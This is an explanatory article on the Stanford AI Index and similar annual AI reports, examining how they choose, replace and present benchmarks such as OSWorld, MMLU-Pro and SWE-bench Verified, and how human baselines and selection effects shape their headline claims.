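# The Stanford AI Index and other annual reports as records of AI progress

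## What annual AI reports are and how they began

Annual AI reports gather measurements of artificial intelligence for people who do not follow the research closely, such as officials, journalists and company managers. One of the best known is the AI Index, from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) includes results for AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer work, the best agent's success rate rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, about six percentage points below the rate for people who took the same test.

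A benchmark such as OSWorld is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents 369 tasks that run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the tester can reset after every attempt. The AI agent receives a written instruction, observes the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard through short pieces of code. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a task to duplicate the last two slides of an open presentation. When the agent stops, a script checks whether the machine is in the right state, not how the agent got there. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns the point for each by declaring that it cannot be done. The best system tested in the paper was OpenAI's GPT-4, working from a text description of the screen. It scored 12.24%,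 which is the source of the "roughly 12%" quoted above.

The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark, used as a reference line. The comparison depends on which group is chosen. For OSWorld, it was computer science students with basic software skills who had not seen the tasks or the particular programs before. They completed about 72% of the tasks and took a median of just under two minutes per task. Office workers who use spreadsheets all day might well have done better, which would have made the same agent look further behind.

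Benchmark scores usually appear first on a leaderboard, a public table of systems' results kept by the benchmark's makers or a third party. The OSWorld team maintains one for its benchmark. Epoch AI runs a wider collection of benchmark results, from which Stanford HAI took its OSWorld figures. A leaderboard changes whenever somebody adds a result. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a software company's copy of the official table from 7 August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the leading entry, Intelligence-Indeed Agent, at 90.2%. The table also records each test's conditions, such as the maximum number of steps and whether the system could act by writing code.

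Scores that high bring a benchmark close to saturation, the point at which it no longer separates the best systems. A model can saturate a benchmark without mastering the underlying skill. Epoch AI interprets a near-perfect score on OSWorld as showing that a model can do simple, realistic jobs in common open-source programs, such as adding page numbers to a document. The usual response to saturation is to build a harder benchmark. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes the successor from the same makers, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each.

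An edition is one year's issue of a recurring report, and every edition has a data cut-off, the date after which new results no longer enter it. Stanford HAI gives the cut-off for its technical chapter only as "early 2026". The edition came out on 13 April, when Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, summarised it on the institute's website. On 5 March, however, OpenAI, in *Introducing GPT-5.4*, had already reported a score of 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, the revised version of the benchmark, against 72.4% for humans. Readers in April therefore saw agents below the human baseline when one had passed it five weeks before. (The cut-off can also vary inside one edition: the chatbot ratings in the same chapter run to March 2026, while the OSWorld chart stops at 2025.)

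That OSWorld chart is a time series, meaning it plots scores on one measure at successive dates. Many other charts in the AI Index are snapshots, which rank current systems at one date. For example, in the chart for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, the top fifteen models all score between 87% and just over 91%. It shows which models were ahead in early 2026 but not how fast any of them were improving. The chatbot ratings differ from test scores because they have no answer key. Arena computes these chess-style ratings from people's votes between two anonymous chatbot answers, and Stanford HAI uses them to compare companies and countries.

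### What a yearly report adds to a leaderboard

A government office might wait for an annual report, even though leaderboards are free to consult at any time, partly because the report offers a selection of results. The technical chapter of the 2026 AI Index covers more than thirty benchmarks, from language and video to law, finance and robotics, but only eleven of them appear in its main chart comparing AI with human performance. The fifteen "top takeaways" at the front use a single benchmark, OSWorld, to represent the progress of computer-using agents. A reader who starts with the takeaways therefore relies on the choices someone made at each of these steps.

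A report also records results as of a fixed date, whereas new results replace old ones on leaderboards, and sometimes the benchmark itself changes. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group behind OSWorld, announced that it had dealt with more than 300 problems in the benchmark, including tasks that no longer worked because websites had changed. Epoch AI found that this update altered most of the task instructions, and that the team had since altered about another 10%. The 66.3% figure in the April 2026 edition will not change, so a civil servant can cite it by page number and a critic can look up the same page.

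Annual reports also put numbers into words. A row in the OSWorld table gives a model's name, a step limit, a percentage and several yes-or-no columns, which are of little use to a minister. In its takeaways, Stanford HAI describes the result as a leap from 12% to about 66%, and adds that agents still fail roughly one attempt in three. Both statements describe the same 66.3% success rate, but they leave rather different impressions. Most people who hear of an AI benchmark will hear of it in a sentence of this kind.

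Old editions remain available, so later readers can compare them with what happened. The *2021 AI Index Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) said that language systems were advancing so quickly that they had begun to outpace the tests for them. It cited the rapid arrival of human-level scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks that researchers had devised because systems had outgrown its predecessor, GLUE. It also noted that results were levelling off on some of the largest image benchmarks and called for harder ones. Five years later, Stanford HAI described the same problem happening faster, with tests meant to last for years saturating within months. Both editions have their raw data and charts online, so an outsider can rebuild a chart as well as reread the text.

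### From a hundred-year study to a yearly index

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports much less often. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, commissioned a panel on the long-term influence of AI on society. The reactions to its findings led him to design AI100, which Stanford has hosted since its launch in December 2014. *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes the plan for a new panel of experts to reassess the state of AI and its effects on people, typically every five years and for at least a century. Barbara Grosz was the first chair of the committee that directs the study, and Peter Stone chaired its first panel.

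The organisers had expected to spend several years preparing, but within a few months they concluded that AI was entering daily life too fast for that and shortened the schedule. A panel of seventeen published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. It relied on expert judgement and looked fifteen years back and fifteen years ahead at eight areas of life in North American cities, including transport, healthcare and education. The panel wanted to give the public an accurate picture of AI to replace ideas from science fiction.

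The AI Index began as an annual complement to the larger studies, which were five years apart, a long gap in such a field. A steering committee under Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist, set out to track the volume of activity in AI, its technical progress and its effects on society. AI to ROI's *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*, a newsletter's guide to the latest edition, dates the series to 2017. The 2026 edition is the ninth, so one calendar year had no edition. The readership has been broad throughout, and Zhang and colleagues listed policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the general public. They expanded the technical chapter in 2021 after respondents to a survey of more than 140 readers asked for improvements to it.

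The kind of AI these reports cover has changed. In their 2018 column, Grosz and Stone distinguished AI built for particular applications from a general-purpose AI that could make any device more intelligent, which they described as science fiction. Most of the systems in the 2026 rankings are general-purpose models, which the Index tests on tax questions, olympiad mathematics and desktop software.

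### Reports from investors and governments

Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and Ian Hogarth started the next series, publishing the first State of AI Report on 29 June 2018. Benaich writes in *State of AI Report* that the two wrote it together until 2022 and that he has been the sole author since. The report is a free slide deck, which has come out each October since 2020. It has always covered research, industry and politics, and ended with predictions for the year ahead. Zhang and colleagues thanked Benaich and Hogarth among the contributors to the 2021 AI Index.

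The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that has long compared people's skills across countries, approached AI through work and schooling, asking which human abilities machines can now match. Its AI and Future of Skills team worked on this for five years with more than 50 outside experts and released the AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. OECD staff wanted indicators that reflect current research and that readers without technical training can understand. They drew up nine scales for human abilities such as language, vision and social interaction, each with five levels, from basic function at level 1 to full human equivalence at level 5. The scales are meant to let analysts compare the level an occupation demands with the level AI has reached. The indicators are not yet an annual publication. They came out as a beta version, and the OECD has promised a full one once it has collected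 comments and settled a procedure for regular updates.

Governments also wanted a common account of the evidence on risk. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of them backed the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), released in February of that year, reviews published research and for the most part does not include new tests. It cites, for instance, an estimate that the complexity of software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 that draws on the institute's own test results.

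The funders of these publications vary as much as their authors. jc-aiwiki, a reader's online notes on the 2026 AI Index, lists six supporting partners: Google, the US National Science Foundation, OpenAI, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the data company Quid and the technology firm Infosys. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index* lists the same six. The Index ranks models made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Jack Clark of Anthropic sits on its steering committee, most of whose members are academics. Stanford HAI describes the Index as independent. Most of the funding amounts are not public, though Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — AI Index* records one grant of $78,000 in September 2021. Benaich states that no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors the State of AI Report; the firm that produces it invests in AI companies.

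| Report | Author | Funder | Main readers | Published | Unit of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | Stanford HAI and a steering committee | Six partners, including Google, OpenAI and the US National Science Foundation | Policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists, the public | April (2026 edition) | Benchmark scores, often as a percentage of the human baseline; Arena ratings |
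| State of AI Report | Benaich | Air Street Capital | Investors, industry, policymakers | October | No single unit; selected findings and graded predictions |
| AI Capability Indicators | OECD staff and over 50 experts | OECD | Policymakers, AI researchers | June 2025 (beta) | Capability levels 1 to 5 on nine scales |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Independent experts under Yoshua Bengio | UK government, which runs the secretariat | Policymakers | February (January in 2025) | No single unit; a written review of evidence |
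| Frontier AI Trends Report | UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Policymakers, the public | December 2025 | Results of the institute's own tests |

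## How the AI Index chooses and replaces its benchmarks

About half of the benchmarks in the AI Index changed between its last two editions. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers 29 tests, and the same chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers 33. Only 14 tests appear in both. (These counts follow the chapters' tables of contents, leave out special features, and treat MMLU and its harder version MMLU-Pro as two tests.)

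| Field | In both editions | Left after 2025 | New in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | MMLU-Pro, Arena, Berkeley Function Calling, MTEB | MMLU, Arena-Hard-Auto, WildBench, MixEval | None |
| Images and video | MVBench, Arena (vision) | VCR | Video-MMMU, Video-Bench, VBench-2.0 |
| Speech | None | LRS2 | None |
| Coding | SWE-bench | HumanEval, BigCodeBench, Arena (coding) | Terminal-Bench, Vibe Code Bench |
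| Mathematics | FrontierMath | GSM8K, MATH, Arena (maths) | MathArena |
| Reasoning | MMMU, GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, PlanBench | ARC-AGI | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Finance and law | None | None | TaxEval, MortgageTax, CorpFin, Finance Agent, CaseLaw, LegalBench |
| Agents | GAIA | VisualAgentBench, RE-Bench | OSWorld, WebArena, MLE-bench, Cybench, τ-bench |
| Robotics | RLBench | None | BEHAVIOR-1K |

The AI Index dropped speech recognition as a subject and added finance and law, with six tests between them. It also increased the number of agent tests from three to six.

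Older editions used different measures of progress. The 2021 edition tracked automated theorem provers, which are programs that search for formal proofs. It also used SuperGLUE as its example of rapid progress in language. By 2025, SuperGLUE no longer had its own chart and appeared as one line in the chart comparing AI with human performance.

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that a system has to sort into categories, also had no section in the 2025 edition or the next, though Stanford HAI notes that past editions covered it extensively. Stanford HAI explained in 2025 that researchers had moved on to video and to questions about pictures that require common sense. ImageNet's line remains in the comparison chart, whose axis starts in 2012.

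### Why tests leave

Stanford HAI seldom explains why it drops a benchmark. The 2026 chapter doesn't list the benchmarks that were dropped, so the closest thing to a reason is what Stanford HAI wrote about each one in the last year it appeared.

| Test that left | Best result in the 2025 edition | Comment in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 100% | Basic coding tests were becoming saturated |
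| MATH (competition mathematics) | 97.9% | Above the human baseline of 90% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.7% | Close to saturation; models may have seen the questions in training |
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 92.3% | Critics had found wrong or very simple questions |
| LRS2 (transcribing speech in television clips) | 1.3% of words wrong | Little room for improvement |
| VCR (common sense about pictures) | 85 | Level with the human baseline for the first time |
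| BigCodeBench, hard set (practical programming) | 35.5% | Far below the human standard of 97% |

Saturation explains most of the rows in this table, but not the last one. BigCodeBench was new in 2024, and the Index dropped it a year later even though the best model failed about two thirds of its hard tasks. The Index also dropped RE-Bench, a set of complex tasks for agents, although AI systems had not saturated it. The best systems scored four times as high as human experts with a two-hour limit, but the humans scored twice as high as the AI with 32 hours.

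The availability of data may also have affected which benchmarks the Index dropped. In 2025, Stanford HAI used Papers With Code, a public collection of results, for its MMLU, LRS2, HumanEval and GSM8K charts and for most of its MATH chart. The 2026 chapter omits all five charts and no longer lists Papers With Code as a source.

The AI Index does not drop a benchmark as soon as it is saturated. The 2024 edition described MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval as saturated, but the 2025 edition still included a chart for each. The discussions of benchmarking in the 2025 and 2026 chapters do not set a score at which a benchmark must be removed.

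### From MMLU to MMLU-Pro

The best documented case of replacement is MMLU, which researchers at four American universities created in 2020. Its multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing yields about 25%. RoBERTa, one of the earliest models tested, scored 27.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 92.3% in September 2024, above the human baseline of 89.8%.

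A team at Toronto, Waterloo and Carnegie Mellon released MMLU-Pro in 2024. They removed trivial and faulty questions from MMLU, added harder ones and raised the number of options to ten, which cuts the score for guessing to about 10%. According to Stanford HAI, models typically score 16% to 33% lower on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. The new test also separates models that scored almost the same on the old one. GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro. Rewording the prompt changed scores by 4% to 5% on MMLU but by only about 2% on MMLU-Pro.

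Stanford HAI's 2025 AI Index gave a time series of MMLU scores from 2019 to 2024 and ranked fifteen models on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro scores ranged from 71.6% to 84.0%, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in first place. The 2026 edition has only the MMLU-Pro ranking, although the section is still headed MMLU. Its fifteen models scored between 87.0% and 91.2%, so the lowest score is higher than the top score in the 2025 ranking.

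A reader with only the 2026 edition cannot see this large improvement, because the old time series ended and no new one replaced it. MMLU-Pro is also becoming less useful for distinguishing the top models. The gap between first and fifteenth place shrank from about twelve points to four in one year. MMLU was in roughly the same condition when people began looking for a harder benchmark.

### Where the scores come from

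Stanford HAI collects scores from leaderboards, public repositories and company disclosures, such as papers, blog posts and product releases, rather than running the tests itself. The 2026 chapter contains 44 charts of model scores. According to their printed credits, 21 came from the leaderboards of individual benchmarks, eight from the evaluation company Vals AI, five from Arena, five from single research papers and three from Epoch AI. Stanford HAI credits the remaining two to itself.

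Vals AI has disproportionate influence because its eight charts include all six on finance and law. One of the chapter's highlights is that models now score between 60% and 90% in professional fields such as tax and legal reasoning, and all of those scores come from the company's website. The scores may be right, but the chapter has no second source to compare them with.

When developers publish results for their own models, Stanford HAI "assumes that company-reported results are accurate". The 2025 chapter states this rule in nearly the same words. Both chapters also contain reasons to doubt it. In 2025 Stanford HAI reported that developers' MMLU scores sometimes differed by as much as five percentage points from scores academic researchers later obtained. Google, for example, had published an MMLU score for Gemini Ultra using a prompting technique that other developers did not use. In the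 introduction to the 2026 edition, the Index's co-chairs write that independent testing "does not always confirm what developers report".

The rule mattered a good deal in 2025. Epoch AI had tested six models on FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, and none solved more than 2%. Stanford HAI charted those results alongside the 25.2% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model, so the tallest bar by far was the only one based on a developer's own figure.

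In 2026, none of the 44 charts directly cites a company announcement as its source, but companies' figures still appear in other ways, such as in the chapter's timeline of new models. The timeline gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of over 77% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. The same model scores 71.4% in the chapter's SWE-bench chart, which includes only results from one standard agent program so that differences reflect the model and not the software around it. The gap of about six points between the two scores is larger than the gap between first and ninth place in the chart.

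Leaderboards have a different weakness in that they contain only what somebody has submitted. In the 2026 chart for Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, the only entries from the largest American developers are GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Stanford HAI concludes from this chart that no model had reached the human baseline as of 2025, but the chart supports that conclusion only for the models it lists.

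Stanford HAI probably has to rely on others for benchmark scores. The 2026 edition names seven staff and researchers, two of them students, who produced nine chapters. Rerunning 33 benchmarks on dozens of models would be a different kind of project. But they could use a single symbol on each chart to distinguish scores measured by developers from those measured by outsiders.

### Rankings without a past

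Of the 44 score charts in the 2026 chapter, 28 are snapshots and 16 are time series. All eight charts from Vals AI are snapshots, and all three from Epoch AI are time series. Four of the time series are in the chapter's opening overview, and the other twelve each follow a single benchmark.

A snapshot has no earlier scores to compare with, and the models on it also change. When a strong new model arrives, the weakest one drops off the chart, so the lowest score shown rises even if no existing model has improved. The number of bars can also mislead. On the 2026 chart for ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid puzzles, four of the fifteen bars show the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, at different settings.

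Readers can sometimes infer a little history from the models' names. On the TaxEval chart, a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024 scores about 74.5%, and the leader in early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scores 77.1%. This rough comparison suggests that models barely improved on tax questions in more than a year. On CaseLaw, which tests research in court decisions, GPT-4.1 comes second with 69.9%, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2. The cause of these results might be the models, or it might be the tests, since wrong answer keys or strict grading can hold scores down. Progress looks quite different in the chapter's time series, and the charts don't highlight the contrast.

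Stanford HAI also changes the type of chart it uses for a benchmark from one year to the next. MMMU, which asks college-level questions about diagrams and other images, had a time series in 2025 and a ranking in 2026. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,700 expert questions, and FrontierMath both changed from a ranking to a time series. FrontierMath's 2025 ranking covered the benchmark in general, and its highest score was the 25.2% that OpenAI had reported. The 2026 time series covers only Tier 4, the hardest group of problems, so it starts near zero and rises to 31.3%.

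### Is AI capability accelerating?

The first takeaway of the 2026 edition is that AI capability is accelerating rather than levelling off. The first takeaway in Stanford HAI's *2025 AI Index Report* (2025) was only that performance on demanding benchmarks "continues to improve". Stanford HAI supports the 2026 claim with human-level results on several tests, figures for how many people use AI, and a rise on SWE-bench Verified from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year.

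A rise in a score over one year measures the speed of progress but not its acceleration, which is a change in speed. Measuring acceleration requires at least three scores on the same test, so that the second gain can be compared with the first. Successive editions provide these for a few benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score rose from 38.8% to 87.7% and then to 93%, a gain of 48.9 points followed by one of 5.3. The second gain was also smaller on MMMU, where the best score rose from 59.4% to 78.2% and then to 88.2%, although the last figure comes from a different source.

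A model at 87.7% has only 12.3 points left to gain, so it could not have repeated the previous year's rise however much it improved. The smaller gain therefore doesn't show that progress slowed, either. Percentage scores understate progress near the top of the scale and, less obviously, near the bottom.

An invented example shows how this affects an annual report. Suppose that AI improves at a constant pace, and that the odds of success (successes per failure) on every test multiply by six each year. A new test enters the report when the best model scores 5%, which is one success for every nineteen failures. The next year the odds are six to nineteen, a score of 24%, and the scores in the following years are 65%, 92% and 99%. The editors drop a test once the best score has passed 90%, and they add a harder test every second year.

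| Edition | Test A | Test B | Test C | Largest gain in the edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 5% | | | |
| Year 2 | 24% | | | 19 points |
| Year 3 | 65% | 5% | | 41 points |
| Year 4 | 92%, then dropped | 24% | | 27 points |
| Year 5 | | 65% | 5% | 41 points |
| Year 6 | | 92%, then dropped | 24% | 27 points |
| Year 7 | | | 65% | 41 points |

From the third year on, each edition can report that AI gained at least 27 points on a difficult test in a single year. Progress on each test also seems to speed up at first, with a gain of 19 points followed by one of 41. The flat part of the curve never appears, because the editors have dropped the test by then. This happens even though the underlying pace stays the same, and it requires no dishonesty, only that the editors prefer tests that are still difficult.

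The real Index resembles the example in several ways. In 2025 the first highlight of the technical chapter was about MMMU, GPQA and SWE-bench, all of which researchers had introduced in 2023. In 2026 it was the gain of 30 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which was new in 2025. The makers of that test had tried each question on leading models and rejected it if a model could answer it. A low starting score was therefore part of the design, and the best model in the 2025 edition got 8.8%. (The makers also speculated that scores might pass 50% by the end of 2025. On the figures in the 2026 edition, the best was 38.3%.)

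Scores on the agent benchmarks added in 2026 have followed similar curves. Scores on WebArena, which sets tasks on realistic websites, rose from about 15% to 74.3%, and those on MLE-bench, which uses machine learning competitions, rose from about 17% to 64.4%. Scores on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, rose from 15% to 93%. If Stanford HAI treats Cybench as it treated HumanEval and MATH, it will soon drop the benchmark, and the Index will not record the years when scores level off.

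The selection effect is real, but it acts mostly on the single-benchmark charts and the highlights that draw on them. The chart of scores against human baselines kept all eight of its 2025 lines in 2026 and gained three more, so it still shows the flat tops of ImageNet and SuperGLUE. An editor who wanted only steep curves would also have kept BigCodeBench, where models had much room to improve, and would not have added six finance and law tests on which the leading models are almost level.

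The headline may still well be true. A better test would use a scale with no ceiling, such as the length of the software tasks that agents can complete. A constant doubling time on that scale would mean steady exponential growth, and a shrinking one would mean that progress was accelerating. Testers would not need a new set of questions to see this, as long as they could keep finding longer tasks.

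### The case for replacing tests

An index that never changed its benchmarks would be worse. If the imaginary report above had used only test A, its yearly gains would have been 19, 41, 27, 7 and 1 points. A minister reading the last edition would have concluded that AI had stalled, even though it was improving exactly as fast as before.

When models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between their scores may have little to do with ability. Some of the questions they still miss have wrong answers in the key, so a model marked wrong may be right. Questions from old tests also circulate on the internet and end up in the text developers collect as training data, so a model may reproduce a memorized answer it could not have worked out. In the 2025 chapter, Stanford HAI cites a study by the company Scale that found significant contamination of this kind in many models' results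 on GSM8K.

The abilities worth testing also change. Ranking chatbots on whether they could operate a desktop computer would not have been useful in 2021. If the editors had waited for a test with ten years of history, they would have had nothing to report about agents.

The sensible compromise is to run the old and new tests side by side for a few years and evaluate some of the same models on both. The 2025 edition did this for MMLU, though the overlap lasted only one edition. GPT-4o scored 88.0% on the old test and between 72.6% and 77.9% on the new one, depending on the version. With enough such pairs, a statistician can estimate how scores on one test correspond to scores on the other and join them into a single long series. Stanford HAI has not published such a series in either chapter.

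### Who decides

The AI Index's steering committee has eighteen members, including co-chairs Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International. Seven members have posts at Stanford. Five list a company among their affiliations in the 2026 edition: Jack Clark (Anthropic), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). The first four companies develop AI models. Google and OpenAI are among the Index's six supporting partners.

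The committee's involvement with benchmarks is less clear. In 2025 Stanford HAI credited the committee with choosing the notable model releases in the timeline, and "the AI Index team" with choosing one benchmark for each task in the human comparison chart. Sha Sajadieh, the editor-in-chief, and Loredana Fattorini, the research manager, do the daily work with three affiliated researchers and two students. Stanford HAI thanks fifteen contributors for the 2026 technical chapter, and eight of them sit on the committee, including Niebles and Shoham but not Clark or Manyika.

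Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), a news item about the previous edition, calls the Index an "independent initiative" under a committee from universities and industry. In the 2026 introduction, Stanford HAI notes that organisations with a stake in AI produce much of the data about it, and presents the Index as the most comprehensive "independently sourced" account available. "Independently sourced" is a fair description of the charts from Epoch AI or academic leaderboards, but it fits less well with the Index's rule of accepting developers' own scores as accurate.

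Neither chapter shows any sign that a company has shaped the choice of tests to suit its models. Stanford HAI publishes results that make no company look good, such as the best model's score of 50.6% at reading clocks. Still, such influence would be hardest to detect in the choice of benchmarks. The public raw data does not include the tests the editors rejected or their reasons. A short log of additions and removals, with a sentence on each, would provide most of that information. The editors invite readers to email ideas for the next edition.

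## How the AI Index converts scores into comparisons with humans and between countries

Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports that models have matched human experts on several hard tests, and that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It compares models with people by dividing a model's score by a human one, and it compares countries by turning a difference in Arena ratings into a percentage. Both calculations are simple, but the results depend on choices that aren't visible in the percentages, such as which people took the test or where a rating scale starts.

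### Dividing by the human score

The rule for the human comparison chart appears in Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the chapter of the Index on benchmarks. For each benchmark, the AI Index team takes the best model's score in a given year and expresses it as a percentage of the human baseline:

relative performance = 100 × (best model's score ÷ human baseline)

A value of 105% means that the model's score was 1.05 times the human baseline, so with a baseline of 60%, the model's score would be 63%. The chapter contains the figures needed to calculate three of the chart's eleven lines.

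| Benchmark | Best model | Human baseline | Relative performance | Who the humans were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 66.3% | 72.35% | 91.6% | Computer science students new to the tasks |
| MMMU | 88.21% | 88.60% | 99.6% | The best-scoring human expert |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.0% | 81.2% | 114.5% | Experts who validated the questions |

Stanford HAI uses a common scale because tasks such as sorting photographs and operating a desktop computer differ in difficulty, and 70% may be a poor result on one test and an excellent one on another. The human score gives readers a reference point they already understand. Dividing by it also corrects for some faults in a test. If one question in ten has a wrong answer in the key, both people and models lose those points, and 90% may be the best score anyone could get.

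The range of this scale differs between benchmarks, however. A perfect score would be 138% of the human baseline on OSWorld, 123% on GPQA Diamond and 113% on MMMU. The bottom of the scale varies too. Random guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%, which is 28% of the human baseline.

Two agent benchmarks in the same chapter show how much the comparison depends on the human score. The best agents complete 74.3% of the tasks on WebArena and 74.5% on GAIA, a test of questions that require web browsing and file handling. People scored 78.24% on WebArena and 92% on GAIA. Stanford HAI's formula therefore gives 95% for WebArena and 81% for GAIA, although the agents' scores on the two are almost the same.

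A ratio of successes can also hide a large difference in failures. On GAIA, the agents fail 25.5% of the time and people 8%, so the agents fail about three times as often. On WebArena, they fail only 1.2 times as often. On GPQA Diamond, the best model's relative performance is only 114.5%, but the experts got 18.8% of the questions wrong, nearly three times the model's 7%. For tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, the ratio of failures is probably the better guide.

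The human comparison chart leaves out WebArena, GAIA, Video-MMMU and ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks. All four would have added a line that ends below 100%. The best model reaches 89% of the human baseline on Video-MMMU and about 56% on ClockBench. The chart can fit only a limited number of lines, and Stanford HAI warns that its selection covers tasks that are easy to evaluate in a structured way and may not reflect everything that real use requires. Even so, a reader who sees only the chart gets a more favourable picture of AI than a reader of the whole chapter.

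### The people behind the 100% line

The "human baseline" line represents different people on each benchmark. On OSWorld it shows how students scored, but on MMMU it shows the best score among the human experts. The experts' average cannot be higher than their best score, so models would have reached the average no later, and probably sooner. Stanford HAI writes that the leading model is within 0.4 percentage points of the MMMU baseline, which a reader could easily take to mean that a typical expert still has a slight lead.

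Testing conditions also affect these comparisons. In a separate feature on long documents, Stanford HAI mentions LongBench v2, where human experts scored 53.7% and the best model 57.7%. By the Index's formula, the model reached 107% of the human baseline. But the experts had only 15 minutes for each question about a very long text, and they might well have outscored the model with much more time.

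The date when AI passed the experts on GPQA Diamond depends on the human baseline. Stanford HAI puts it in late 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%. The best score was 38.8% a year earlier and 93% in 2025. In a May 2026 evaluation, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), a government body that tests advanced models, measured 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table uses these scores to show when AI would have passed the experts under other, invented baselines.

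| If the experts had scored | Relative performance of the best 2025 model | Year in which a model first passed them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 132.9% | 2024 |
| 81.2% (the actual baseline) | 114.5% | 2024 |
| 90% | 103.3% | 2025 |
| 95% | 97.9% | 2026 |

Scores rose so steeply during 2024 that any baseline between 38.8% and 87.7% gives the same year. A lower baseline in that range would have moved the date some months earlier within the year, while a panel that scored 95% would have delayed it by more than a year. The claim that models have passed the experts on this test is fairly safe by now, but the date depends partly on the people Stanford HAI compared them with.

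### "Near 100%" on SWE-bench Verified

Stanford HAI's first takeaway is that AI capability is accelerating. As evidence, it reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 60% to "near 100%" of the human baseline within a year. The benchmark has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each one, the model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it cannot see.

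The same edition, however, ranks Claude 4.5 Opus first on SWE-bench Verified with 76.8%, or 384 of the 500 problems. This score and the earlier statement can both be true only if the human baseline is not far above 77%.

Stanford HAI does not state the human baseline for SWE-bench. The SWE-bench ranking has no human line, unlike the charts for OSWorld, MMMU and GPQA Diamond, and the chapter's appendix gives score sources and works cited but no baseline for this test. Readers can only infer it from the scores. If "near 100%" means at least 95% of the baseline, a top score of 76.8% implies a baseline between 77% and 81%. The team may instead have used a higher score from a different set-up. The best published result in February 2026 was 80.9%, which would imply a baseline between 81% and 85%. Readers cannot tell from either estimate who the people were, how long they had or whether they attempted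 all 500 problems.

A baseline of 100% is also defensible, because every problem in SWE-bench comes from an issue that programmers had already resolved. Against that baseline, the best model in the ranking reached 76.8% of human performance. This standard would be harsh, because it compares one model with many specialists who each knew their own project. But it shows how much the headline depends on the human baseline, which the edition doesn't give.

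The wording also changes between the front of the report and the chapter. In the chapter's overview, Stanford HAI writes that "performance rose from approximately 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025". The sentence omits the words "human baseline", although the surrounding paragraph is about human baselines. The best model in the chapter's own ranking failed almost a quarter of the test's problems, so anyone who quotes the sentence by itself will wrongly tell readers that AI now solves nearly every one.

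In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had created, and urged other developers to do the same. Stanford HAI published the AI Index seven weeks later. The report's section on SWE-bench does not mention the announcement, and describes the Verified version as using problems checked by people to make grading more accurate.

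OpenAI had examined the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the hidden tests. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. In one case, a new function must be called `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gives it another name fails. Other tests check for features that the description leaves out.

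The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, or 82 problems. OpenAI describes them as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. If nobody could pass any of them without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%. This might explain a human baseline of around 80%, if that is what Stanford HAI used, and would mean that the baseline partly measured the test's faults.

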